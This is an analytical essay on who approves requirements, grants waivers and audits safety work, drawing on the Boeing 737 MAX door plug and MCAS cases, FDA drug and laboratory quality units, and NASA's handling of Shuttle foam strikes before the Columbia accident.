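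Nobody therefore inspected the closure of the plug, because the inspection depended on a record that production workers had to create. Suppose, as an invented example, that mechanics remove 1,000 parts in a year and write records for 900 of them. They refit 1% of the recorded parts wrongly and 20% of the other 100, since people who do not know that they need a record probably do not know the steps listed in it either. That makes 9 faults among the recorded jobs and 20 among the rest. Inspectors who check every recorded job and never make a mistake will find only the first 9, so they will miss 69% of the faults despite inspecting 90% of the work. More skilled inspectors would not find the other 20, because those jobs have no records.

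Release was the last chance to catch the error. The FAA, a government agency with no stake in Boeing's production schedule, released this aircraft. It had withdrawn Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and still held that power when Alaska Airlines received the aircraft at the end of October 2023. When the FAA released the aircraft, the empty bolt holes were already behind a wall panel, and the paperwork gave the agency no reason to look there.

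The error seems to have been rare. Operators inspected almost all of the 171 grounded aircraft within about six weeks, and every plug they checked had its bolts. Boeing also found 62 documented cases since 2018 of workers opening or removing a plug, although this count excludes any cases that nobody recorded.

Some of the later remedies do not rely on anyone's memory. Boeing staff now inspect the bolts on every new aircraft that has these plugs, whether or not a record shows the plug was opened. Boeing and Spirit have also designed lanyards that keep removed bolts hanging in view, and extra retaining devices that prevent the wall panel from being fitted until someone engages them. In May 2025 Boeing expected to begin installing these in 2026, once the FAA had certified them.

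### Earlier findings about the removal process

At the ten nuclear plants in Lochbaum's study, internal auditors had found none of the reported problems. Boeing's auditors, by contrast, had repeatedly found problems with the removal of parts. In November 2021 they reported unauthorised removals on the 737 line, and in October 2022 they found that workers there were not consistently identifying removed parts. Similar faults appeared in audits of other production lines. Employees filed 35 internal reports about Boeing's instruction on removing parts between January 2019 and April 2024. The instruction also featured in 16 compliance cases with the FAA from 2018 to 2023, nine of which Boeing had disclosed itself.

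Boeing's responses to these problems had little effect. It revised the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023, issued 12 quality alerts about it from 2020 onwards, and ran workshops and training. The FAA accepted each corrective action. One Boeing vice president told the NTSB that when people failed to follow the instruction, the company clarified it or added to it, which made it more complex over time. Each nonconformity thus made the instruction longer and harder to follow. The missing record broke a company requirement that by 2023 was itself close to inadequate, because many of the people it applied to could not easily tell when it applied.

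Boeing's inspectors could reject five rivets on one aircraft, but doing so did not change the instruction. A quality function with authority over procedures could have withheld approval of the next revision until someone had watched inexperienced mechanics use it. This would have extended its role only fairly modestly, since judging whether a mechanic can follow a document takes much less engineering knowledge than judging a limit on metal fatigue. Boeing could also have simplified the instruction without giving anyone new powers, and by 2023 it had known about the problem for ten years.

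The FAA's audits missed the pattern. Between October 2022 and September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged breaches, without mentioning the removal instruction in any of them. Yet other FAA records contained the compliance cases about the instruction, and several FAA inspectors knew of its history. The agency normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, so evidence of the older part of the pattern was being lost.

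DOT OIG, which began examining the same system before the accident, reached a similar conclusion. The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three fiscal years, when its policy required 54, but the production problems persisted. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, so 300 audits would cover about 4% of them even if each examined a different process. Inspectors chose what to audit, often in areas they already knew, and had no complete list of the processes their colleagues had checked. They also seldom worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, and the door plug was closed on a Tuesday evening.

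### Quality assurance for aircraft software

DO-178C, the standard for software in an aircraft's electronics, gives quality assurance a role much closer to auditing than that of factory inspectors, who measure the product. System engineers decide what the software must do and how serious a failure would be. A separate standard for aircraft systems, ARP4754, gives the guidelines for rating that seriousness, according to Ansys, a vendor of engineering software. DO-178C uses the rating to set the objectives that the software team must meet, and identifies those that need independence, meaning that somebody other than the developer does the checking.

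The software team writes its plans at the start. For DO-178B, the earlier version of the standard, the magazine Communications of the ACM lists plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management (keeping track of versions) and quality assurance, along with standards for requirements, design and code. Engineers then review and test the software. For the most critical programs, they must show that each condition in a decision can independently change its outcome. The International Federation of Airworthiness, an industry body, calls full coverage on this test a principal driver of cost and schedule.

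Quality assurance staff do not normally run these tests. They check throughout the project that the engineers follow the approved plans and meet the standards. They must be independent of the developers, which under DO-178C includes having the authority to ensure that the problems they find are corrected. This gives them more influence than an auditor whose report a manager can ignore, but they have no say over what the software should do.

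A requirement might tell the software to push the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor shows the wing meeting the air at more than 14 degrees. A quality assurance engineer would check that the right people had reviewed the requirement, that a test existed for it, and that the version tested was the version installed. System engineers decide, as part of their safety assessment, whether 14 degrees is the right number and whether one sensor is enough. This division of labour is sensible because few quality specialists could make those decisions. But a badly chosen requirement could go through the whole software process without anyone breaking a rule.

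### The 737 MAX certification

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added MCAS, a flight control software function that moved the tail surface to push the nose down when the wing appeared to be meeting the air too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS, working as its requirements specified, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

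Those requirements depended on an assumption about pilots. The FAA's guidance for aircraft systems bases the acceptable frequency of a failure on its severity. A "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, because it expected pilots to recognise the movement quickly and counteract it.

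The choice of category changed the limit by a factor of 10,000. A fleet of 350 aircraft flying eight hours a day accumulates about a million flight hours a year. That fleet could have ten unwanted activations a year under the limit for a major failure, but only one in about a thousand years under the limit for a catastrophic failure. A design that depended on a single sensor could hardly have met the stricter limit.

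Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator, but the NTSB found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the false sensor reading that caused it. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of a bad sensor, which include a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the accident flights had to diagnose the fault amid these alarms, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

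No inspector in the factory could have found this error, because each aircraft matched its approved design. A software quality assurance team working to DO-178C would have had no reason to object either. The people who could have caught it were those at Boeing and the FAA with the power to approve or reject the safety assessment, but they did not require a realistic test of the assumption about pilots. According to a Bloomberg account of an inspector general's report (Insurance Journal, 2021), the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees it trusted to approve designs and was short of engineering resources.

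### Reforms and their results

Regulators and Boeing have since changed the factory inspection of aircraft, the right to release them, and how manufacturers look for hazards that their rules do not cover.

The FAA grounded the 737-9s with door plugs the day after the accident, and later that month it stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production. According to FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the agency also put more inspectors on site and carried out a six-week audit of Boeing and Spirit, which found multiple alleged breaches of quality control requirements. It later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. The production cap probably mattered more to Boeing than the fines, since each aircraft it could not build was worth far more than $3.1 million.

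Boeing added inspections at nine critical points in the build. Under a new "move ready" rule, an aircraft must stay at its factory position until workers have completed set milestones, unless managers assess the risk and plan for it. This would have made it harder to send the Alaska aircraft down the line with its rivets unfinished. New members of the door team must also practise each listed task ten times under supervision. Only specially trained staff can now create a removal record. This should reduce errors in the records, but an untrained mechanic can still take out a bolt without a record.

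The third change requires manufacturers to have a safety management system (SMS), a formal process for identifying hazards, judging the risk and checking whether the controls work. The FAA published the rule in April 2024, and Boeing has until 28 May 2027 to comply. A quality system checks whether the aircraft matches its design. An SMS should also cover whether the design, instructions or training are good enough, so in principle it addresses inadequate requirements. An FAA witness told the NTSB that any issue found by the quality system should prompt a risk assessment under the SMS.

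Boeing's experience so far gives some reason for caution. It agreed to create an SMS in a 2015 settlement with the FAA, and a voluntary version began operating in June 2021. Under that system, Boeing started a risk assessment of part removals in June 2023, three months before someone opened the Alaska aircraft's plug, but the assessment was still under way when the plug came off in flight. The NTSB interviewed 15 people who worked on or around the 737 line, and none could explain what an SMS was. It judged the programme immature and noted that the FAA had not formally overseen it. Board member Michael Graham was more positive in a separate statement in June 2025, writing that Boeing had taken at least 20 corrective actions and had clearly improved its processes. The NTSB had wanted to survey safety culture across the workforce, but a long strike prevented this, and it asked the FAA to convene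 an independent panel instead.

Meanwhile Boeing has regained the power to certify its own aircraft as airworthy. In 2024 DOT OIG had criticised the FAA for having no criteria for deciding when to return that power. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the findings on production quality were comparable whoever issued the certificates (FAA, 2026), and Boeing resumed issuing all of them on 20 July 2026. By that summer the FAA had also raised the limit on 737 MAX production from 38 a month to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

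The comparison is decent evidence that Boeing's ODA staff were not more lenient than the government's inspectors, but weaker evidence that either group would catch a hidden fault. Inspectors who look at the same finished aircraft and records will tend to miss the same things, and in 2023 the FAA itself certified the aircraft without finding the missing bolts. The FAA was also reporting on the success of its own policy. Its better argument is that letting Boeing issue certificates again frees FAA inspectors to look for defects earlier in the build, when parts such as the bolts are still visible.

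How well they do that depends on the FAA's audit system, which the agency is still repairing. DOT OIG made 16 recommendations in 2024, and the FAA's target dates for responding run from September 2025 to March 2028. In June 2025 the NTSB also recommended that the agency build records that would show when a fault recurs, and that it stop discarding them after five years.

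## Approving specifications in drug manufacturing and auditing laboratory studies

Boeing's inspectors could reject a rivet but had no say over the removal instruction that mechanics found hard to follow. Quality staff in American drug factories can also reject instructions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, medical devices and most food, gave them this power in its drug manufacturing rule of September 1978. Twelve weeks later it issued a rule for laboratories that test product safety, but that rule gave quality staff no power over requirements. The FDA published its replies to objections to both rules, so its reasons for the difference are fairly easy to trace. The replies about factories are in FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, and those about laboratories are in the Federal Register (1978).

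### The quality control unit in a drug factory

The drug rule gives its powers to a "quality control unit", although the unit does much more than test products. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows a company to designate "any person or organizational element" as the unit, so in a very small firm it can be one employee.

Before a company starts producing a new tablet, its staff write the specifications, which are the limits that the ingredients and tablets must meet, and the procedures for making and testing them. The "appropriate organizational unit" drafts laboratory specifications and test methods, and the quality control unit reviews and approves them (*General requirements*, reproduced by LegalFix). Production procedures need approval from both the department concerned and the quality control unit (*Written procedures; deviations*, CustomsMobile). The quality control unit's approval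 power covers every procedure or specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity (*Responsibilities of quality control unit*, eCFR).

The unit then approves or rejects the ingredients, containers and labels as they arrive. This guards against basic errors, such as one known to the FDA in which a manufacturer used spirits of camphor in place of castor oil. During production, workers record each step as they do it and must record and justify any departure from the written procedure. The unit also approves or rejects the part-finished material.

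Nobody may ship a finished batch until the quality control unit has reviewed and approved its production and control records. If the batch fails a specification, or yields far fewer tablets than its ingredients should have made and nobody can explain why, the company must investigate thoroughly. The eCFR's *Production record review* requires the investigation to extend to other batches that may have the same problem, including any that customers already have. When a contractor makes the tablets, the quality control unit at the company that owns them must still approve or reject them.

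The rule also requires manufacturers to have written procedures for evaluating each drug's quality standards every year. This review gives them a regular occasion to reconsider limits that may be inadequate.

The 1978 rule did not require internal audits, although an FDA employee had asked for them during the consultation. The FDA saw considerable merit in the idea, but company programmes ranged from elaborate audits to superficial inspections about once a year, and the agency thought nobody had yet sufficiently defined or tested what a useful programme should contain.

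### Drafting and approving

The FDA first proposed that the quality control unit "perform" the duties relating to quality control. Manufacturers objected that their scientists and engineers designed the drugs and processes, and knew far more about them than the unit did. The agency agreed that the unit should not duplicate or take over this work, and changed "perform" to "be responsible for".

Under the final rule, a company may let the people it considers best qualified choose a specification. For example, the shipping department may choose the specifications for packaging. The unit must then make sure that the specifications are appropriate and that people follow them. If another department has the relevant expertise, the unit must make sure that the company has used it.

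Some manufacturers wanted the expert departments to approve procedures without the quality control unit. They argued that quality staff could not know enough about production, engineering, research and safety. The FDA refused. It replied that it had never expected the unit to be expert in everything, and that the unit's job was to review procedures for anything that might affect the drug's safety and quality. Taking approval away from the unit would diminish the authority the agency thought the quality function should have.

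The agency added that approval by quality staff was already industry practice. That helped the agency answer complaints about cost, but it gave no figures showing that factories whose quality staff approve specifications make fewer defective drugs.

The FDA's rule is weaker on independence. One commenter warned that a company could place the quality unit under its production department, which would create a conflict of interest. The FDA replied that the rule did not subordinate the unit's authority to anyone or dictate how companies organise themselves, and it declined to say to whom the unit should report. The rule has no equivalent of the nuclear requirement for independence from cost and schedule, so a drug company's production director can set the pay of the quality manager who has the legal power to reject a batch.

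### The quality assurance unit in a laboratory

The FDA wrote the laboratory rule after its investigators found that laboratories had not followed acceptable practice in some safety studies that companies had submitted. In a typical study, researchers dose rats with a drug for months and then examine their organs. They follow a protocol, a written plan that covers matters such as the animals, doses and measurements. A scientist, the study director, is responsible overall for carrying out the study and for interpreting and reporting the results.

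The quality assurance unit keeps a schedule of the laboratory's studies and a copy of each protocol. It inspects every study while it is in progress. If it finds a problem likely to affect the study's integrity, it must tell the study director and management immediately, and it sends them regular written reports on smaller problems. It checks that someone authorised and documented each departure from the protocol. At the end it compares the final report with the raw data, then signs a statement giving the dates of its inspections and of its reports to management. FindLaw sets out these duties in full.

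The FDA rejected a commenter's suggestion to replace "inspect" with "audit" because "audit" might mean only a detailed review of records, and the agency wanted the unit to watch the work, according to the Federal Register. It also rejected random sampling. Sampling can work when people repeat the same procedure many times, but an inspector can learn little about one phase of a study by inspecting another. At first the unit had to inspect any study longer than six months every three months. The FDA later relaxed parts of the rule, after inspections found that most laboratories were following it, and the current rule requires only inspections at adequate intervals.

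The unit is still an audit-only function, because it has no say over requirements. The sponsor, usually the company whose product the laboratory is testing, approves the protocol, and the study director approves changes to it. If the unit reports that a technician weighed the rats a week late, the study director and management decide whether the delay matters.

More than 100 comments objected to some or all of the section on the quality assurance unit. Some predicted that the cost would put small laboratories out of business, some that quality staff would interfere with scientists' judgment, and some that there would be too few qualified people. The FDA replied that the unit's function was "administrative rather than scientific", so it would not interfere with the study director's control and its staff did not have to be scientists. The agency agreed that the unit should not try to judge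 the scientific merits of the final report.

The FDA also refused to allow a study to have more than one director, because in its experience divided responsibility could lead to conflicting instructions. A quality unit with a veto over the protocol would have weakened the director's control in much the same way.

The different uses of tablets and studies probably also help explain the choice, although the FDA did not make this argument. A batch of tablets normally goes to patients without anyone at the FDA examining it, so the factory's quality staff may be the last people able to stop it. A safety study goes to the FDA, whose scientists can criticise the protocol or discount the result. Tablets also have limits they should meet, whereas a study is meant to find out something nobody knows yet.

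This arrangement can let a poor protocol run to the end. Suppose a drug damages the liver in one rat in ten, and the protocol calls for ten rats at the relevant dose. The chance that none of them shows the damage is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 50 rats it would be about 0.5%. The quality unit could inspect the smaller study perfectly, confirm that the laboratory dosed ten rats, and sign an accurate statement. Someone at the sponsor should have asked for more animals, and an FDA reviewer might ask for a new study months later.

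The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has similar principles for laboratories, and FDA's *Organization & Personnel* compares the two sets. The OECD also expects quality staff to be familiar with the test procedures and has them verify that the study plan contains the required information. That check would catch a plan that omitted the number of rats, but not necessarily one that gave too small a number.

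FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016) proposed that laboratories have a complete quality system, but the regulation in force in January 2025 still gave the quality assurance unit its old monitoring role.

| Power | Drug factory's quality control unit | Laboratory's quality assurance unit |
|---|---|---|
| Write criteria | Not required; other departments may draft them | No |
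| Approve or reject criteria | Yes | No; the sponsor approves the protocol and the study director approves changes |
| Grant waivers | Reviews recorded departures and the reasons for them | No; checks that someone authorised and documented each one |
| Inspect | Tests or examines materials and products | Watches each study in progress |
| Release or hold | Yes | No |
| Audit | Reviews every batch record; the rule does not require wider audits | Compares the final report with the raw data |

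A laboratory's quality unit has less power than a drug manufacturer's but is more independent. It must be entirely separate from the people who direct and carry out the study, although the director of one study may serve as the quality unit for another. It also has no stake in the protocol, whereas the drug manufacturer's unit approves the limits it enforces and so is partly judging its own work when a drug proves too weak in use.

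Laboratory staff can also report their findings with less fear of the regulator. The FDA decided not to routinely ask for the unit's reports of problems, because it thought reading them would make the unit's inspections less candid. It can still check when inspections took place, ask management to certify that people are following up the findings, and seek the reports in court.

### A tablet at 94.2%

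Suppose each tablet must hold 95 to 105% of its stated dose. A finished batch tests at 94.2%, and the production manager asks to reduce the minimum to 94%. The batch is only 0.8 percentage points short, and scrapping it would be expensive.

Suppose also that the development scientists chose 95% because patients need at least 90% of the dose, the tablets may lose up to four percentage points before they expire, and the laboratory test is rarely off by more than one point. The limit is 90 + 4 + 1 = 95%. A batch that tests at 94.2% might contain only 93.2%, and could fall to 89.2% by its expiry date. A limit of 94% would leave no allowance for error in the test.

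If the factory's quality unit had the same powers as the laboratory's, its staff would check that the analyst had followed the test method and report to management that the batch had missed its limit. They might also advise against lowering the limit. If the managers lowered it anyway and released the batch for sale, the unit would check whether the right person had authorised and documented the change, and would find the paperwork in order.

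The drug factory's unit must make separate decisions about the batch and the limit. It must reject the batch for sale as it stands, because the batch does not meet the specification in force. When a commenter suggested wording that might have allowed easier tests for ingredients, the FDA replied that once a company has set appropriate specifications, testing against less stringent ones is not acceptable. The company may be able to reprocess the rejected material and test it again instead of destroying it.

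The company must also find out why the batch was weak. If a worker weighed out slightly too little of the drug, every tablet may hold about 94%. If the mixer left the powder uneven, some tablets may hold 80% and others 105%, and the average would hide this. The company has to check other batches that the same fault may have affected.

The unit can then consider the limit on its merits. Someone from production or development would draft the change with the evidence for it, and the quality unit would approve or reject it. Companies may change their specifications when there is good reason. But in its replies about departures from a standard, the FDA insisted that a company must justify them and not merely explain them, by showing that the departure is needed and does no harm to the drug. "The batch failed" is an explanation. New data showing that the tablets lose only two points in storage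 would be a justification, and would support a limit of 90 + 2 + 1 = 93%, lower than the one the production manager asked for. (For a drug that the FDA has approved individually, the company would normally need the agency's agreement as well before loosening the limit.)

The unit may therefore approve a change, such as a lower limit, but somebody outside production has to be convinced first. Its staff should still be wary of new data that appear the day after a batch fails, since people under pressure tend to look only for evidence that would justify releasing the batch.

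The production manager might instead ask the laboratory to test again until the batch passes. Suppose the true figure is 94.2% and the test has a standard deviation of half a point. One retest has about a 5% chance of reading 95% or more, but ten retests have about a 43% chance of at least one such reading. The laboratory unit could catch this by comparing the report with the raw data, where the failed tests should appear, and the drug unit could catch it by reviewing the batch's laboratory records before release. An audit is enough to expose a hidden result, but it cannot stop managers from openly lowering the limit.

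### How approval power fails

Approval does little good if the approver does not examine the content. In *The Role of the Quality Unit* (BioPharm International, 2017), the consultant Siegfried Schmitt describes a common division of labour. Many companies have both a quality assurance department and a quality control department with its own laboratories, and the department that will use a procedure writes it. According to Schmitt, quality assurance normally signs to certify that the writers used the right template and followed the company's process, not that the procedure is technically correct. Quality control staff do vouch for the content of the laboratory procedures they write.

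A company that works this way has turned approval into something close to an audit. This can be safe if a competent person in the other department has checked the numbers. The FDA said in 1978 that the unit could rely on other people's expertise, but it also made the unit responsible for ensuring that specifications were appropriate. A tablet limit of 93% that ignored losses in storage could pass a check that the document followed its template. To catch the error, the approver would at least have to ask where the figure came from and whether anyone had stored the tablets and tested them later.

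In other companies, people outside the quality unit hold this power. A maker of lidocaine cream, a local anaesthetic, left the authority to approve and reject batches out of its written description of the quality staff's duties, according to an FDA inspection finding reproduced by FDAnews. Someone outside the quality unit had reviewed and approved a batch's manufacturing and quality control records and released the batch. In July 2025 FDA inspectors cited a company in Medley, Florida, under the heading "Authority lacking to review records, investigate errors", according to RegDataLab. The agency graded the inspection "voluntary action indicated", meaning it found problems but did not plan to take enforcement action.

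Even a unit with full authority needs time to use it. A hypothetical reviewer who gets 20 batch records of 200 pages each in a 40-hour week has 36 seconds a page. That reviewer would have little chance to notice an odd reading, let alone question the limit next to it. Any company that raises its output without hiring more reviewers leaves them less time for each page.

Problems that quality staff find may also never reach the people who could deal with them. In 1978 the FDA reported that it had sometimes found senior company officials unaware of problems their own quality control systems had identified. Its rule therefore requires companies to have procedures for telling these officials about investigations, recalls and inspection findings if they are not already involved.

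### What inspection counts show

FDA inspectors use Form 483 to list factory conditions that they think may break the rules. In the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in September, they cited drug companies most often under paragraph (d) of the section on the quality control unit. That paragraph accounted for 243 of 2,837 drug citations, or 8.6%, according to GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*. Inadequate investigation of discrepancies and failures came second, with 164. The same two led in 2024, with 184 and 116, according to *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

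GMP Insiders interprets the pattern as a sign that quality units do not consistently govern their factories, but the citation figures do not fully support that conclusion. Paragraph (d) requires the unit's responsibilities and procedures to be in writing, and requires staff to follow them. A strong unit could therefore be cited for an outdated manual, while a unit with a perfect manual might escape citation even though its director overrules its rejections, unless inspectors found out. The second most common citation is more worrying for patients, because a company that does not investigate a weak batch may keep making weak tablets.

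The trend is also hard to interpret. Citations under paragraph (d) rose by 32% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of drug inspections stayed at about 1,900 a year, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025*. But other citations rose more, by 41% for inadequate investigations and 49% for missing or inadequate production procedures. Factories may have got worse, inspectors may have got stricter, or the FDA, which selects sites with a risk model rather than at random, may have chosen worse factories to inspect. The published counts also leave out forms that inspectors prepared by hand, according to the FDA's *Inspection Observations*, and each entry depends on an inspector's judgment.

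Warning letters, which the FDA sends about more serious violations, need the same care. Consultants at The FDA Group drew lessons for quality teams from a 50% rise in letters from the agency's drug centre in 2025. Reed Smith counts 249 letters about drugs that year, up from 167 the year before, but attributes the rise largely to a crackdown on deceptive advertising that began on 9 September. *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025), an article about factory quality, reviewed 85 letters to drug manufacturers that the FDA posted between January and early December.

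Having a quality unit does not guarantee that it works, and weak ones come up repeatedly in the letters. *Quality Unit Oversight Failures* analyses three letters, to companies in China, India and Malaysia, and finds that the oversight faults went beyond isolated procedural lapses. Epstein Becker Green's *At the Half No Free Kicks in FDA's 2026 Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's review, lists inadequate quality units among the recurring problems in letters to foreign factories in the first half of 2026, along with poor laboratory controls and unreliable data.

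None of these sources can show how many bad specifications quality units have stopped. Inspectors don't write a citation when a unit sends back a draft limit and the scientists tighten it. The counts also have no comparison group, because every drug manufacturer under the rule must give its quality unit the power to approve specifications. The case for that power rests mostly on reasoning like the tablet example. The citations are good evidence that companies often fail to give the unit clear procedures or to investigate what it finds.

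### Europe's Qualified Person and the device rule

In the European Union, a drug company cannot release a batch until a Qualified Person, a named individual with the education and experience that EU law specifies, has certified it. The Qualified Person certifies that the manufacturer made and checked the batch in line with the law and the drug's marketing authorisation, the licence to sell it. American companies have more choice about who signs, and the head of quality may approve every batch or delegate the task to subordinates.

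A Qualified Person could not certify the tablets at 94.2%. EU guidance allows some discretion after an unexpected event in manufacturing, but only if the batch still meets its registered specifications. The Qualified Person does not set those specifications either. The company proposes them, and the regulator accepts or refuses them when it licenses the drug. The role therefore strengthens the power to release, but leaves the company's scientists and the regulator to correct a badly chosen limit. Naming one person makes it harder for a company to blame a committee, although that person may still be an employee who has to tell their own managers that a batch is unfit for sale.

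The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation for medical devices, in effect since February 2026, takes a different approach. It adopts most of its requirements from ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers, and does not give one quality unit a general power to approve or reject specifications. Companies must review and approve documents before use, hold design reviews and record who authorised release, but they largely decide who does each job. They must also run internal audits, and auditors may not audit their own work.

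FDA inspectors can now read the reports of those audits, which the previous device rule normally kept from them. In 1978 the agency feared that this kind of access would make laboratory inspections less candid. It is too early to tell whether device makers will respond by writing blander reports or by correcting problems sooner because an inspector might ask about them. Eglovitch (2026) reported in May, in *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*, that the most common findings from the first inspections under the new rule concerned risk management, outsourcing and purchasing, and complaint handling.

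## Who may grant exceptions to safety requirements at NASA and in the US Navy

A drug factory's quality unit can refuse to loosen a specification. But a limit can also lose its force without anyone changing it, if managers repeatedly let work proceed in breach of it until the breach is normal. People who can grant waivers therefore have much of the same power as those who write the requirements. On the Space Shuttle, NASA left both powers with the programme managers who were also responsible for costs and launch dates.

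### Foam strikes on the Space Shuttle

The Shuttle's crew flew in the orbiter, a winged spacecraft attached at launch to a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Foam kept ice from forming on the tank. Anything that broke off during the climb could hit the orbiter's heat shield, parts of which were soft enough to mark with a light press of a thumbnail. The designers therefore required the critical zone of the tank to shed no debris beyond what normal heating wore away, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). They specified that the heat shield should withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a desk, so the shield was adequate only if the tank shed almost nothing.

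NASA did not meet the debris requirements on any mission. Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles after the first flight in 1981, and over the life of the programme orbiters landed with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. The largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, where struts joined the orbiter to the tank. The left ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell.

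When a Shuttle lost foam during launch, NASA could declare an "in-flight anomaly", which one of its offices then had to fix or prove harmless before the next launch. In 1983 managers closed the first bipod foam anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles, although nobody had dealt with the foam. In 1990 engineers poked vent holes in the foam to release the trapped gas that they thought was blowing pieces off. In 1992 a piece about 26 by 10 inches came away, and the orbiter returned with the largest area of tile damage in Shuttle history. One office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another called foam loss "not a flight or safety issue". These claims differ because an accepted risk may kill the crew, but managers have decided to run it. Nobody noticed two further losses, in 1992 and 1994, until after the Columbia accident.

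The deadline for closing anomalies also slipped. In March 1992 NASA launched a Shuttle with an open foam anomaly for the first time. After a different part of the tank shed foam in 1997, NASA flew nine missions while trying remedies, then closed the anomaly because the shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". According to the Board, this was the level of earlier flights, which had also violated the requirement.

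In October 2002 a 4 by 5 by 12 inch chunk of the left bipod ramp hit one of the booster rockets. NASA's photographic analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew of. Programme managers refused and asked the tank project to find the cause by 5 December, after the next planned launch. They later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight. Because the event was not officially an anomaly, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at the review of Columbia's readiness to fly, and nobody did.

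At a review on 31 October 2002, the tank project argued for flying because 112 flights, including three with known foam losses from the bipod ramp, had ended without dangerous damage. Three safe landings are weak evidence, because even if such a loss destroyed the orbiter one time in four, three flights with losses would all end safely 42% of the time (0.75³). NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam on a given flight, but its sample left out three known losses. The Board put the chance of a foam loss at about 10% per flight. Over the next two flights, that meant a 19% chance of at least one foam loss instead of 2%.

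The head of the safety office questioned the project's reasoning at that review. The participants then agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", and the launch went ahead with the tank unchanged. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, foam from the left ramp struck and breached the front edge of the orbiter's left wing. Hot air entered the wing during the return on 1 February, and the orbiter broke up, killing its crew of seven.

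The managers were under pressure to keep flying. They had promised to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which by late summer 2002 meant ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Board described what had happened to the foam requirement as the "normalization of deviance", a phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The requirement was still in force, but managers had found an acceptable reason for each breach.

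### Waivers that nobody reviewed

The foam decisions worked like waivers, but the Shuttle programme also had thousands of formal waivers. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA listed 5,396 critical items. For 4,222 of them, a failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those (77%) had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace the part.

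Many of these waivers were probably reasonable, since some parts of a spacecraft, such as a wing, cannot have a backup. But more than 36% of the 3,233 waivers, or over 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years, and the reasons for granting them might no longer hold. One engineer spending a working day on each waiver would need about 13 years to review them all. In 1988, two years after the loss of the Shuttle Challenger, a committee had already found NASA's waiver process subjective, with few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting a request. The written justifications seemed biased towards proving that the design was safe.

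### The safety office

NASA had tried to make its safety staff independent after Challenger. The commission that investigated the accident recommended a safety office that had direct authority across the agency and reported to NASA's head. NASA created the office in 1986 but left safety staff at its field centres dependent on the programmes for funding. A government review in 1990 found that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation, and another team repeated the concern about independence in 1999.

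By 2003 the Shuttle programme decided how much safety work it would buy from the centres, so it could reduce a safety team's budget by ordering less. The Board found that one official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He advised the programme's manager on safety, and before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters that covered his own work.

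The safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so in meetings they could either approve the engineers' work without checking it or argue against people who almost always had more information. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit to see whether the foam had damaged it, programme managers refused. The engineers then had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The safety staff at the meetings during the flight were largely silent.

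The 99% estimate was badly wrong even though it came from headquarters, outside the Shuttle programme, so independence alone would not have been enough. Better statistics would probably have helped more there than a separate budget.

### Two bodies outside the programme

The first of the Board's two linked recommendations was that NASA create an independent technical authority, an office outside the project that would own technical requirements. Only this office could waive technical requirements and standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, own the system of hazard reports and independently verify that a Shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

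Second, the headquarters safety office should have direct authority over everyone in the Shuttle's safety organisation, and its own funding. The Board thus gave requirements and safety assurance to two different bodies, both outside the programme. Warwick, in the magazine Flight International, quotes Board member Stephen Turcotte's argument against leaving waivers with the programme: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

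Under this split, assurance staff would not have to judge their own rules, and engineers who understood foam would set the limits on it. But the division was incomplete, because the technical authority would have verified launch readiness against its own requirements.

Under this scheme, the programme's managers could not have decided for themselves how to handle the October 2002 foam loss. The technical authority would have decided whether it was an anomaly, whether the tank could fly without meeting its requirement, and whether the next Shuttle was ready. It might have accepted the same weak argument from past success. But its engineers would have had no launch date to meet, and they would have been clearly responsible for a bad decision.

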